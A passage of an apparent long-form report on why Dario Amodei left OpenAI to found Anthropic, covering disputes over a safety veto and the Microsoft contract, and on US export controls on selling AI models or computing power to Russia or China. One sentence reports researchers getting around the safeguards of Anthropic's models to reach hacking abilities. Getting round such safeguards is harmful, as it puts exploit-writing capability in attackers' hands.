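The truce that came with Amodei's promotion lasted only a few months. Altman then summoned both Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him by urging colleagues to complain to the board. They denied it. Altman told them he had heard it from another top executive, so Daniela called her into the room, and the executive said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

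Hagey and Jin tell the story in this order, and Farrow and Marantz found a record of the meeting in Amodei's notes. Both reports may come from the Amodeis and their friends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than confirmation from an outsider would be. The executive's reaction could mean that Altman invented his source or misremembered who had told him, or that she had complained to him in private and didn't want to admit it in front of the people she had accused. None of this explains why Altman would deny a statement that two people in the room had just heard him make, unless he thought they had misunderstood him.

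Altman had some reason to be suspicious, since Daniela's husband sat on the board and complaints about Altman could easily reach at least one director. But encouraging staff to tell the board about problems with a chief executive is not obviously a plot, because supervising the chief executive is one of the board's main jobs. By the end of 2020 the siblings were secretly planning with colleagues to leave OpenAI, not to remove Altman, and those plans do not show that they were organizing anything against him at the start of the year.

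In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another, which made matters worse. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw his review. The procedures he objected to may well have included checks that the safety group considered essential, so this dispute was much like the one over products.

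### Selling access and the demand for a veto

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By the summer of 2020 the company had an investor to satisfy and was selling access to GPT-3. Amodei disliked this change, and one account lists it among his reasons for losing faith in the leadership. In 2019 he had written to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. He must have seen the customer lists he later compared as an example of this.

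In 2020 Amodei gave Altman a set of conditions for staying. According to both Chinese summaries of Roose's article, he wanted his safety team to be able to stop the release of a new product, and 量子位 describes this as the most important condition. OpenAI refused.

A safety team that can only give advice has the least influence when a product is ready, customers are waiting and the danger is uncertain, which is also when a warning would matter most. A veto would have let the team stop a launch without having to win the argument each time. It would also have given engineers a reason to consult the team while they were still designing the product.

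The proposal, however, gave Amodei a lot of power. He already ran the research that produced OpenAI's main model, and a veto would also have let him decide whether the company could earn anything from it. OpenAI depended on continued investment, and a wrong refusal could have cost it the money for its next model. His critics would have struggled to challenge his decisions, since he could describe almost any objection to a product as a safety issue. A committee of the board could have held the same power without these drawbacks. In September 2024, OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement, giving a safety committee of its board the authority to delay releases. It was therefore reasonable to propose that somebody other than the chief executive be able to stop a launch, but OpenAI had good grounds to object to giving Amodei that power.

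龙 reports that Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped the demand would push him toward a compromise. If so, the refusal was less of a turning point than it appears in short accounts, because Amodei had asked for more than he expected to get.

Hagey and Jin give different terms. Toward the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. Reporting to the board would have let him go over Altman's head on any subject, including releases, so it might have served part of the veto's purpose. His refusal to work with Brockman was personal, or at least had become personal after three years of fighting. Roose writes of several conditions, and the veto and these two demands could all have been among them. But readers who hear only some of them will get a partial view of the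 break, since the veto suggests a dispute about safety and the demands about the board and Brockman suggest one about power.

The Journal's reporters emphasized rank and credit, while Farrow and Marantz, who had Amodei's notes on Altman and Brockman, emphasized broken promises. The Information's profile, whose sources included a former executive who had resented the safety team, stressed Amodei's wish for control. Each emphasis fits the reporters' evidence, and the articles do not contradict one another on the main events.

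In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that distinguished two kinds of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities that AGI created. He thought the best mixture was 75% public good and 25% market, so he did not object to all commercial work. But this mixture would be difficult to fund, because the commercial quarter or investors would have to pay for the other three-quarters, and on Amodei's own theory better models would keep needing more computing power.

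### "The Divorce"

In 2019, well before he made these demands, Amodei considered leaving for DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, suggested that he start his own company instead and take the people who cared about safety with him. At DeepMind, Amodei would have worked under another set of executives, with Google above them, and he might have had the same arguments again. By the end of 2020 he had six co-founders, including Daniela, Kaplan and Clark.

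The seven set up a private Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which means what a person will do if talks fail. Someone with a good alternative can ask for more, because they can turn down any offer that is worse. Amodei's alternative improved as colleagues agreed to join him, while OpenAI's got worse, because it would now lose several leaders at once if the talks failed. In the channel they discussed which researchers to recruit, where to find money, how many GPUs they would need and what to call the company.

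They were still OpenAI employees while they made these plans, several of them in senior posts, and Altman could reasonably have called this disloyal. But people who mean to leave usually prepare before they resign, and Amodei was still offering terms on which he would stay. One person who often talked with the founders told The Information that opposition to OpenAI, and above all to Altman, held the group together. The person described them as adults who seriously believed that Altman would bring about the end of the world. This account is second-hand and from a single source, but it helps explain why seven people with different jobs resigned together.

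Once it was clear that Altman would not meet Amodei's conditions, the group hired lawyers, and Daniela led the talks about how to separate. The group called these talks "The Divorce". California law makes it almost impossible for an employer to stop people from leaving to work for a competitor, which is probably why the two sides bargained over staff and documents instead. The terms in the two summaries of Roose's article were:

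| Subject | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring | The group could recruit OpenAI employees for a few weeks, then could not approach others for a year |
| Documents | The group could take some internal research documents |
| Public statements | Neither side would disparage the other in public |

The hiring terms gave the new company its first employees and gave OpenAI a date after which it could expect departures to slow. OpenAI needed the date because an open-ended contest for staff would have disrupted work on its next model. The agreement on documents is more surprising, given how much Amodei had worried about research leaking out of OpenAI. He presumably thought his own group would handle the research safely.

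Because the two sides had agreed not to disparage each other, their friendly statements from this period are weak evidence of what they thought, even though their memories were freshest then. By 2026, people from both companies were describing the split to reporters in much less friendly terms.

### The December meeting

In December 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when its staff were working from home, OpenAI held a company-wide meeting by video. Altman opened with news about research and then let Amodei speak. Amodei calmly announced that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an organization focused on AI safety. Employees filled the meeting's chat window with shocked reactions. They wanted to know who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be.

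Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat. Moments later the screens of all seven went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

Companies often cut off people who leave for a competitor, and these seven had access to OpenAI's most valuable model. Cutting them off would not have prevented them from copying anything, since they had known for weeks that they were leaving. But it did stop them from using OpenAI's systems to answer colleagues' questions when they were about to start recruiting some of those colleagues. OpenAI may have intended this, or its security staff may have just followed standard procedure.

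The founders met again by video a few hours later. They had no computers from work, no GPUs and no data. According to 龙, they raised their glasses and laughed more than they had in months.

OpenAI announced on 29 December, in its year-end update, that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years, and thanked him for his work. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with them for years to come. OpenAI did not mention Microsoft, the veto or any disagreement, as one would expect given the agreement about public statements. But its description of the new project was fair and matched the memo Amodei had written in his last weeks.

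Accounts differ on how many people left. Roose and The Information count the seven founders. Hagey and Jin write that the Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees had left within weeks of the memo, a number that probably includes people who joined the new company while it could recruit.

### Anthropic in 2021

The founders originally wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems. The name came from a fable at the start of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl to help them without first working out how to control it. Someone had already registered the web address, so they chose Anthropic. The company started in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president.

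In the plan he wrote that year, Amodei described a laboratory where about 50 people would study large models and how to make them safe. He also estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, close to the figure Sutskever had given Musk in 2017. Anthropic's first funding round, announced in May 2021, raised $124 million, a little over 1% of Amodei's estimate. He had left OpenAI distrusting its search for money, but if he meant to build AGI himself, he would soon have to raise money on the same scale.

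Anthropic's early backers included the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, known for supporting effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is now in prison for fraud, invested later. Other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, where Amodei had once thought of working. Many of these people already worried about the dangers of AI, so Amodei could raise his first money without persuading investors that safety mattered.

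By leaving, he also gave OpenAI another competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. The merge-and-assist clause was supposed to prevent this kind of competition in the last stage before AGI, and a laboratory founded to work on safety seems like the sort of project OpenAI had promised to help. But Altman and Amodei would have struggled to agree on when that promise applied, since they had already fallen out over whether Microsoft could block it.

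Anthropic outgrew its plan quickly. It had about 160 employees by the summer of 2023 and, according to Z Finance, more than 3,000 by August 2026.

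## Did these plans cause Amodei to leave?

Some retellings trace Anthropic's founding directly to the countries plan. In its summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, the newsletter AI Fire called a dispute over offering AGI to Russia and China "The Breaking Point" that made Amodei leave OpenAI. It also quoted him as calling the idea "borderline treasonous". In the text that To Vima republished, Hagey and Jin did not quote him but described his reaction in their own words, using the phrase "tantamount to treason".

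AI Fire's claim is true only if Amodei would have stayed at OpenAI without the plan. The plan may have been one of several things that reduced his trust, or it may have come before his departure but had no effect on his decision. The proposal to give Kanye West early access to GPT-3 is a separate question, since it came three years later and Amodei seems to have taken no part in the argument over it.

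### Three more years at OpenAI

The dates are strong evidence against AI Fire's version. OpenAI had dropped the countries plan by January 2018, and Amodei stayed until December 2020. In between, he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and accepted a promotion. When he later set conditions for staying, he asked for a veto over releases, a direct line to the board and a separation from Brockman. None of the reported conditions concerned governments or the sale of AGI.

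Someone who thinks the plan was decisive could reply that it made up Amodei's mind, but he needed three years before he could act on it. People often stay in a job long after losing faith in their employer. In 2017 he had little proof of his theory about scale, but by 2020 he had GPT-3 to show investors, and he had colleagues who were willing to follow him. But he did not need his own company to leave. He had come to OpenAI from Google Brain and could presumably have found another research post quickly, yet the first report of him looking elsewhere concerns DeepMind in 2019.

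Hagey and Jin report that in early 2018, soon after the plan ended, Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Roose reports that the same two men devised the plan, so the condition would have been a sensible precaution against another one. Hagey and Jin instead connect it with the firings of 2017, when a future co-founder of Anthropic lost their job. Even if the plan was also on Amodei's mind, he was willing to keep working with both men as long as someone else ran the company.

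The plan also does not explain why six other people left with him. Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018, according to the Bloomberg program *Inside Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the plan by then, so she would have known of it mainly from her brother and his friends.

The West proposal is an even less likely cause. In 2019, well before Altman wanted to invite West, Kaplan had already suggested starting a new company. If the argument followed West's Grammy video of September 2020, the group around Amodei was probably already forming. The episode could have mattered more to Clark, who had to object to his own chief executive, but he got his way.

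### What the countries plan may have changed

The evidence that the plan did early damage is stronger. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei considered quitting over it at the time. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but did not say who told them this. Farrow and Marantz separately reported talk of resignations among the staff. The published parts of Amodei's December 2017 email contain moral objections but no threat to resign. The report that he considered quitting therefore relies on someone's memory, although his anger is well documented.

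龙 writes that Amodei did not forget that Brockman and Sutskever had seriously discussed an idea he found morally repugnant. Over the next two years he began recording times he thought Altman had misled him. The plan does not clearly explain why he started this record, since the record concerns Altman, while Brockman and perhaps Sutskever devised the plan. Executives explained the plan openly at a company meeting, so nobody seems to have deceived Amodei about it. A few weeks later he was siding with Altman against Brockman and Sutskever.

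If the plan made Amodei lose trust in anyone, it was more likely Brockman, and by 2020 Amodei was saying he could not work with Brockman. This is the most direct connection between the plan and Amodei's departure. But Hagey and Jin do not report him saying this about Sutskever, who had received the same email. Brockman had also fought Amodei over the language project, kept him out of the Obama meeting and written a harsh review of his sister. Those quarrels are a better explanation than the plan for why Amodei singled him out.

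The plan may still have changed how Amodei interpreted later events. A manager who has watched colleagues discuss selling AGI to autocrats will probably be quicker to see bad faith in a contract or a customer list. 龙's summary supports a similar account, in which the episodes together convinced Amodei that the people running OpenAI should not be trusted with AGI. This is plausible but very hard to test. He would surely have been angry about the Microsoft provision even if he hadn't known about the countries plan.

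### How Amodei has explained his exit

Amodei's early explanations were mild. When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, he described its research goals and gave no reason for leaving OpenAI. In March 2022, he and Daniela appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. She said the founders had wanted to make a focused research bet with a small group that shared one vision of AI safety. In September 2023, he told Fortune that a group at OpenAI had believed both in making models bigger and in doing separate work to make them safe. He said its members trusted one another and wanted to work together.

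He was more combative with the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024, rejecting the idea that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disliked the Microsoft deal or opposed commercialization. He noted that he had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself, and said the disagreement was about how to do such things. He added that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In 2025 he told Big Technology that a company's leaders had to be sincere and trustworthy, and that anyone who worked for a dishonest person was contributing to something bad.

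Amodei gave his fullest answer in June 2026, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the extended version of Emily Chang's interview for Bloomberg. He said there had been valid disagreements with OpenAI about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it was hard to stay because he felt that he could not trust someone and that their values were not what they professed, and because he saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". He did not say whom he meant.

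*Inside Anthropic* used a shorter cut of this answer that left out the "disturbing patterns" but kept his complaint that people were not honest. Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026) quoted the part about vision and trust, but said he left over concerns about AI safety and governance. Safety is such a familiar explanation for his departure that the article repeated it even though he had called safety disagreements insufficient in the same answer.

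So his emphasis moved over five years from a shared research program to other people's dishonesty. The agreement not to disparage OpenAI may account for much of this shift, since it would have discouraged harsher comments in 2021. A new company looking for partners also had little to gain from a public quarrel. He may also have come to remember the events more harshly. But trust was already part of his explanation in 2023, when he talked about the colleagues who left with him rather than OpenAI's leaders.

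He did not name the countries plan or West in any of these statements. Before 2026 he could have been keeping a confidence, but that reason had largely gone by June, because the Journal and The New Yorker had both published the story. Chang also invited him to go "beyond the narrative" and name the issues. The plan would fit his complaint about people whose values were not what they claimed, though it fits poorly with his complaint about dishonesty. If he left because of the plan, he had a good opportunity to say so, but his silence does not prove that it was unimportant to him.

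### Safety, money, honesty or control?

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, writes that Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety. The best evidence for this is the merge-and-assist clause, which he put at the top of his demands in 2019. If OpenAI had dissolved itself into a rival that was closer to AGI, he would have lost his position as head of its most important research, so a desire for power alone does not explain why he fought for the clause.

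Amodei has said that such disagreements were not enough to make him leave, but safety may still have contributed by making his other concerns more serious. He believed OpenAI was building something that could cause a catastrophe, and that its leaders would one day have to decide whether to stop. An unreliable boss would therefore be a bigger problem there than at a company that makes accounting software.

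During the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023, a writer for The Information gave a different explanation, saying Amodei had left because he and others were concerned that the company was commercializing too quickly. Amodei had warned colleagues about commercial pressure in 2019, which fits this explanation.

But the employer he considered joining that year was DeepMind, which Google owned, and Anthropic took investors' money within months of its founding. Amodei now says that Anthropic chose business customers because consumer products reward addiction and advertising, and that he learned from watching other companies how a business model can conflict with its owners' values. That objection to consumer products can't be why he left in 2020, when OpenAI was selling GPT-3 to developers and companies and ChatGPT was two years away. Commercialization probably mattered because it meant he had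 to rely on Altman for decisions such as the terms of Microsoft's contract.

Amodei's distrust of Altman explains more of the record than either. In several of the disputes, Amodei thought he had an assurance from Altman and then learned something that seemed to contradict it. This happened with the promise about who would lead OpenAI, the Microsoft provision and the list of GPT-3 customers. Distrust would also explain his interest in DeepMind, where he would have had a commercial owner and less power, but a chief he respected, Demis Hassabis. He told Chang that he had known Hassabis for 15 years and that some people outside Anthropic were trustworthy. Anthropic buys computing power from Google, DeepMind's owner, so this praise may be warmer than his opinion in 2019.

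Another possible explanation is that Amodei wanted control, and his critics can cite plenty of evidence. He fought over titles, credit and reporting lines, wanted to be able to go over Altman's head, and became chief executive of the company he founded. He already had a habit of clashing with institutions before he joined OpenAI. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* quotes Berry, his graduate adviser at Princeton, who called him the most talented graduate student he had ever had and "kind of a proud person". Berry said Amodei's interest in teamwork and technological progress did not suit an academic system that rewards individual achievement.

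The headline of 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a summary of a New York Times profile, describes what Amodei did to Altman with a Chinese word for forcing a ruler from the throne. None of the detailed accounts of 2020 shows him trying to take Altman's job. He asked for concessions, didn't get them and left. In November 2023 OpenAI's board approached him about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. By then he was running Anthropic, so his refusal is weak evidence of what he would have wanted in 2020.

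Wanting control and distrusting Altman are also hard to tell apart as motives. Z Finance reports that Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI systems, and that some people at Anthropic joke that he has a kind of derangement about Altman. Anyone who believes that AGI is coming and that the wrong person may control it has a reason to seek control himself, so he would behave much like an ambitious man with no such fear.

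### Did the two sides disagree about much?

In *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao takes a more sceptical view of the split. She writes that effective altruism's approach to AI safety, with its concern for unlikely but enormous disasters, played a critical role. But she also traces these ideas to OpenAI's beginnings, so Amodei did not introduce them. expanding.mind's *Empire of AI*, a summary of the book, describes three clans that fought for control: Sutskever's exploratory research group, Amodei's safety group and Brockman's start-up group. It says they diverged more in style than in substance.

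Much of the later history supports Hao. Both sides believed AGI was possible, thought bigger models would lead to it, and wanted to be ahead when it arrived. Like OpenAI, Anthropic went on to sell access to its models and raise enormous sums. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accuses the company of making pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse while bringing one closer.

However, what Anthropic became under competition is weak evidence of what its founders wanted in 2020, when Amodei was planning a laboratory of about 50 people. Some differences that look like management style from outside were substantive to the people involved. For Amodei, whether a chief executive told his head of research the truth about a contract determined whether any safety promise OpenAI made was worth having. Hao's argument works better against the idea that Anthropic's founders rejected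 OpenAI's whole project. They objected to how OpenAI's leaders ran it and doubted that those leaders would keep their word.

### Altman's side of the story

Altman has contested some of Amodei's account without giving a full explanation of his own. He told The New Yorker that he remembered the meeting about the alleged plot somewhat differently, and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". A plot to remove him would have required a much more serious response than lobbying and factions among employees, which are a common problem for chief executives.

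Altman made a broader complaint in early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. AInauten's *Altman told staff he tried to "save" Anthropic in Pentagon clash*, a summary of an Axios report, describes Slack messages in which Altman told employees that he was trying to rescue Anthropic, while OpenAI secured the contract Anthropic had just lost. He also complained that Amodei had spent years trying to undermine him. On this view, Amodei left because he lost a long contest for influence. The final terms fit this reasonably well, since Altman could hardly have kept his authority over an executive who answered only to the board.

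Altman has been kinder about Anthropic than about Amodei. *Inside Anthropic* quotes him as saying that despite his differences with the company, "I mostly trust them as a company". He could trust its products or intentions and still believe that Amodei has treated him badly. Amodei has not similarly complimented OpenAI in his explanations of the split.

Brockman places the disagreement earlier than anyone else. Hagey and Jin report that he came to see his 2016 argument with Amodei, about what to tell the public, as showing a core difference between the two companies. In his view, OpenAI believed in telling people what was coming, and the future founders of Anthropic did not. This reading flatters OpenAI, and Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on what AI may do. But the difference was real from 2018 onward, when Amodei's team was hiding its code and messages from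 colleagues.

According to 龙, OpenAI employees privately call the Amodeis power-hungry and accuse them of hypocrisy for warning about AI while speeding up the race. OpenAI's official position gives even less support to the idea that Amodei left over the plan to sell AGI to countries, because the company denies ever having considered a sale to any country.

### Memory and interest

Almost everyone who can explain the exit has something to gain from a particular explanation. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's internal strategy is to present itself as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors. That strategy benefits if the founders left on principle, and the countries plan is especially useful because it shows Anthropic's future leader opposing a sale to dictators. OpenAI, which is preparing its own listing, benefits from a story about ambition and hurt pride because it makes the safety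 complaints look like a pretext.

Amodei's hostility toward Altman and OpenAI has also grown, or at least become more visible, and this probably affects what he remembers. In early 2026 he compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and likened OpenAI to a tobacco company. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, he wrote on Slack of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". Three or four months later he used nearly the same words when he told Chang why he had left in 2020. He may have been describing an old grievance in terms he had used for a recent one. The recent dispute probably did not create the grievance, because Amodei's notes go back to his time at OpenAI, and he was reportedly already calling Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's Slack by the time of the 2023 board crisis.

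People who have made a large and risky decision tend to remember their reasons as clearer than they were. By 2026 the founders had about five years of success behind them and had told the story many times. They could easily have come to remember an objection that Amodei settled in January 2018 as the first sign that he would leave. Altman may likewise sincerely remember ordinary complaints as a campaign against him.

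Sutskever's complaint about Altman makes it harder to dismiss Amodei's distrust as a story that Anthropic invented for its customers. Sutskever never joined Anthropic, and Amodei had once wanted to keep him from running OpenAI, yet in 2023 Sutskever compiled his own dossier accusing Altman of dishonesty. He was not a neutral witness, however, because he too was fighting Altman by then.

### Would he have left anyway?

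One way to weigh the disputes is to remove them one at a time and ask whether Amodei would still have gone by about the end of 2020. The answers are judgments, and the last three are the least certain:

| Without this | Would he probably have left? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The West proposal | Almost certainly | Clark stopped it, and Amodei's reported terms do not reflect it |
| The countries plan | Yes | OpenAI dropped it, and he stayed for three years |
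| The longer customer list | Yes | He already distrusted Altman |
| The fight over the language project | Probably | He won it, though it worsened relations with Brockman |
| The dispute over Microsoft's veto | Perhaps later | It seemed to him to show that OpenAI would not keep its central safety promise |
| The accusation of plotting and the reviews of March 2020 | Perhaps later | They brought Daniela into the conflict and ended the truce |
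| Altman's refusal of his final terms | Perhaps not that year | He had offered to stay if Altman accepted them |

This test is known to mislead when several causes are each strong enough, or nearly so, to produce the result. Removing any one of them changes little, so it can look as if nothing caused it. The disputes over Microsoft, the alleged plot and the customer list all added to the same distrust of Altman. If all of them had gone differently, Amodei might well have stayed to build GPT-4, even without a veto over releases. Removing both the countries plan and the West proposal would probably have changed very little, except that he would have been somewhat less suspicious of Brockman.

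The final terms are harder to judge because Amodei may not have expected Altman to accept them. If Altman had agreed, he would have had to choose between Amodei and his closest ally, Brockman, and share his authority over every major release. Amodei would then have had much of the control his critics think he wanted, but he would still have been working for a man he believed had lied to him. The arrangement probably would not have lasted long.

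## Could an AI company sell such a system to Russia or China today?

An American company could not openly sell AGI to the Russian or Chinese government in December 2026, although no single law forbids it. The obstacles are export controls (laws that ban the supply of certain goods, software or technology to foreign buyers, or require a license for it), sanctions, the companies' own rules, and the Commerce Department's willingness to send a particular company a letter blocking a sale. Much of this did not exist in 2017, when OpenAI discussed the countries plan.

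The rules depend on whether the company sells a model's weights, sells access to the model, or rents out computing capacity. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a buyer who has them and the model's design can run the model without the seller. A customer who buys access sends requests over the internet to a model on the seller's servers. A customer who rents computing capacity gets the use of chips to train or run its own models.

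### The law in 2017

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of items that need an export license. In 2017 the list had no entry for AI models or their weights. Companies could export most commercial software to China or Russia without a license, unless the buyer was on a blacklist or planned a forbidden use such as missile development. Published research was outside the controls, and OpenAI still published much of its work.

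Under the countries plan, OpenAI would have been selling an AGI it did not yet have. Signing a contract and taking the money would not have sent any software abroad, so export controls would probably have applied only on delivery, under whatever rules existed by then. Sharing unpublished research before delivery could have been riskier. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country.

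Selling a foreign government remote access to AGI would have been easier for OpenAI to defend, because it could have relied on opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, the bureau concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It took the same view of foreigners who used software on American servers without downloading it or receiving any code.

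Sanctions were a bigger obstacle with Russia than with China. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States blocked dealings with named officials and companies and restricted lending to large state banks. In December 2016 it also sanctioned two Russian intelligence services, the FSB and the GRU. It had not sanctioned the Russian state as a whole, so a ministry could in principle have been a customer. China had been under an American arms embargo since 1989, which would have covered AGI if the State Department had classified it as a weapon.

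The US government could still have stopped a sale. The president had emergency powers over foreign transactions, and the Commerce Department could use a temporary category, created in 2012, to control items quickly. But officials would have had to learn of the deal and decide that a small laboratory's promise of future technology justified intervening.

### The control on weights that never took effect

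In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025, covered the weights of certain advanced models whose developers kept them private. A summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) during training, over 300 times the roughly 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. The license requirement applied worldwide. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule sorted countries into three tiers, and officials would by default have refused licenses for the lowest tier, which included China.

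Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months, though the Bureau of Industry and Security declined to enforce it. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on 19 November 2026. The new rule also removed the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

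The United States therefore has no control in force specifically for weights, the product that would make a foreign government most independent of the seller. A company that sold them to Beijing would still face more general rules. It would need a license to supply a Chinese or Russian military intelligence agency with almost anything under the bureau's authority. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a transfer of weights is probably a release of technology. This makes weights easier to bring under existing law than access.

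Export controls generally do not cover published software, so anyone in Moscow or Beijing can download a model whose weights an American company has published. Lawyer Joe Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A private sale to one foreign government would therefore face more legal obstacles than publishing the weights.

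### When Washington treated access as an export

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied wherever that person was, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

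The letter came after an American company warned officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, giving users access to hacking abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available globally again. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that OpenAI, meanwhile, had agreed to let the administration screen users of its own new model.

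In 2017 OpenAI's leaders reportedly expected a government to take AGI from any private company that built it. In June 2026 the government left the models with their developers but decided who could use them. That control would have been enough to stop a foreign sale.

The bureau's legal authority to do this is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user of Fable sees only the model's answers and never its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the bureau itself wrote that technology is not released just because someone could get access to it. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule about releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access,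 which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had it.

The Commerce Department's best answer is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Distillation makes selling access less safe than it looks, because a customer can copy some of the model's abilities even if the model never leaves the seller's servers. But the copy is usually weaker than the original, and the seller can limit suspicious customers, so it seems a stretch to treat every foreign user's question as an export because of distillation.

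A customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter. The letter was weak partly because it restricted foreigners of every nationality, while the provision the Commerce Department cited concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An order against sales to only the Russian and Chinese governments would have fit that provision much better. A company could still argue that access was not an export, but it would risk criminal penalties if a court disagreed.

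### Why Russia is the easier case

The United States greatly expanded its restrictions on Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It required licenses for a wide range of technology, generally refused to grant them, and cut off many of the largest Russian banks, so even collecting payment would be difficult. In 2024 the Treasury Department also barred Americans from supplying Russia with IT consulting and with cloud services for certain business and design software. The June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay describes the sanctions as still covering some "cloud-based services".

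These sanctions rest on a law about transactions with foreigners, so the government need not prove that access to a model is an export. The seller could respond that the same law protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. That defense might help someone who sold a chatbot subscription to a Russian student, but it would be a poor basis for a contract with the Kremlin worth billions. China faces no comparable ban on services, so whether access is an export matters much more for sales there.

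### The November rule on computing capacity

The rule of 19 November 2026 covers chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could often rent them in a data center in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote use into line with the limits on physical shipments.

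A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their parent is based in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them, far smaller than the clusters that train leading models.

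Officials will review applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt, so the rule is not a complete ban. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license to continue. The rule also requires licenses for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this requirement.

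The rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which does not directly settle whether a Chinese company may use a model hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic. The company would be buying the model's answers, but chips have to produce them, so lawyers could plausibly argue over whether a very large customer is also buying access to computing power.

| What the buyer gets | In 2017 | In December 2026 |
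| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's weights | No entry on the control list | No entry of their own, but sales to military intelligence need a license and the Commerce Department can require one by letter |
| Access over the internet | Not an export, in the bureau's opinion | Disputed since June; separate sanctions forbid some cloud services for Russia |
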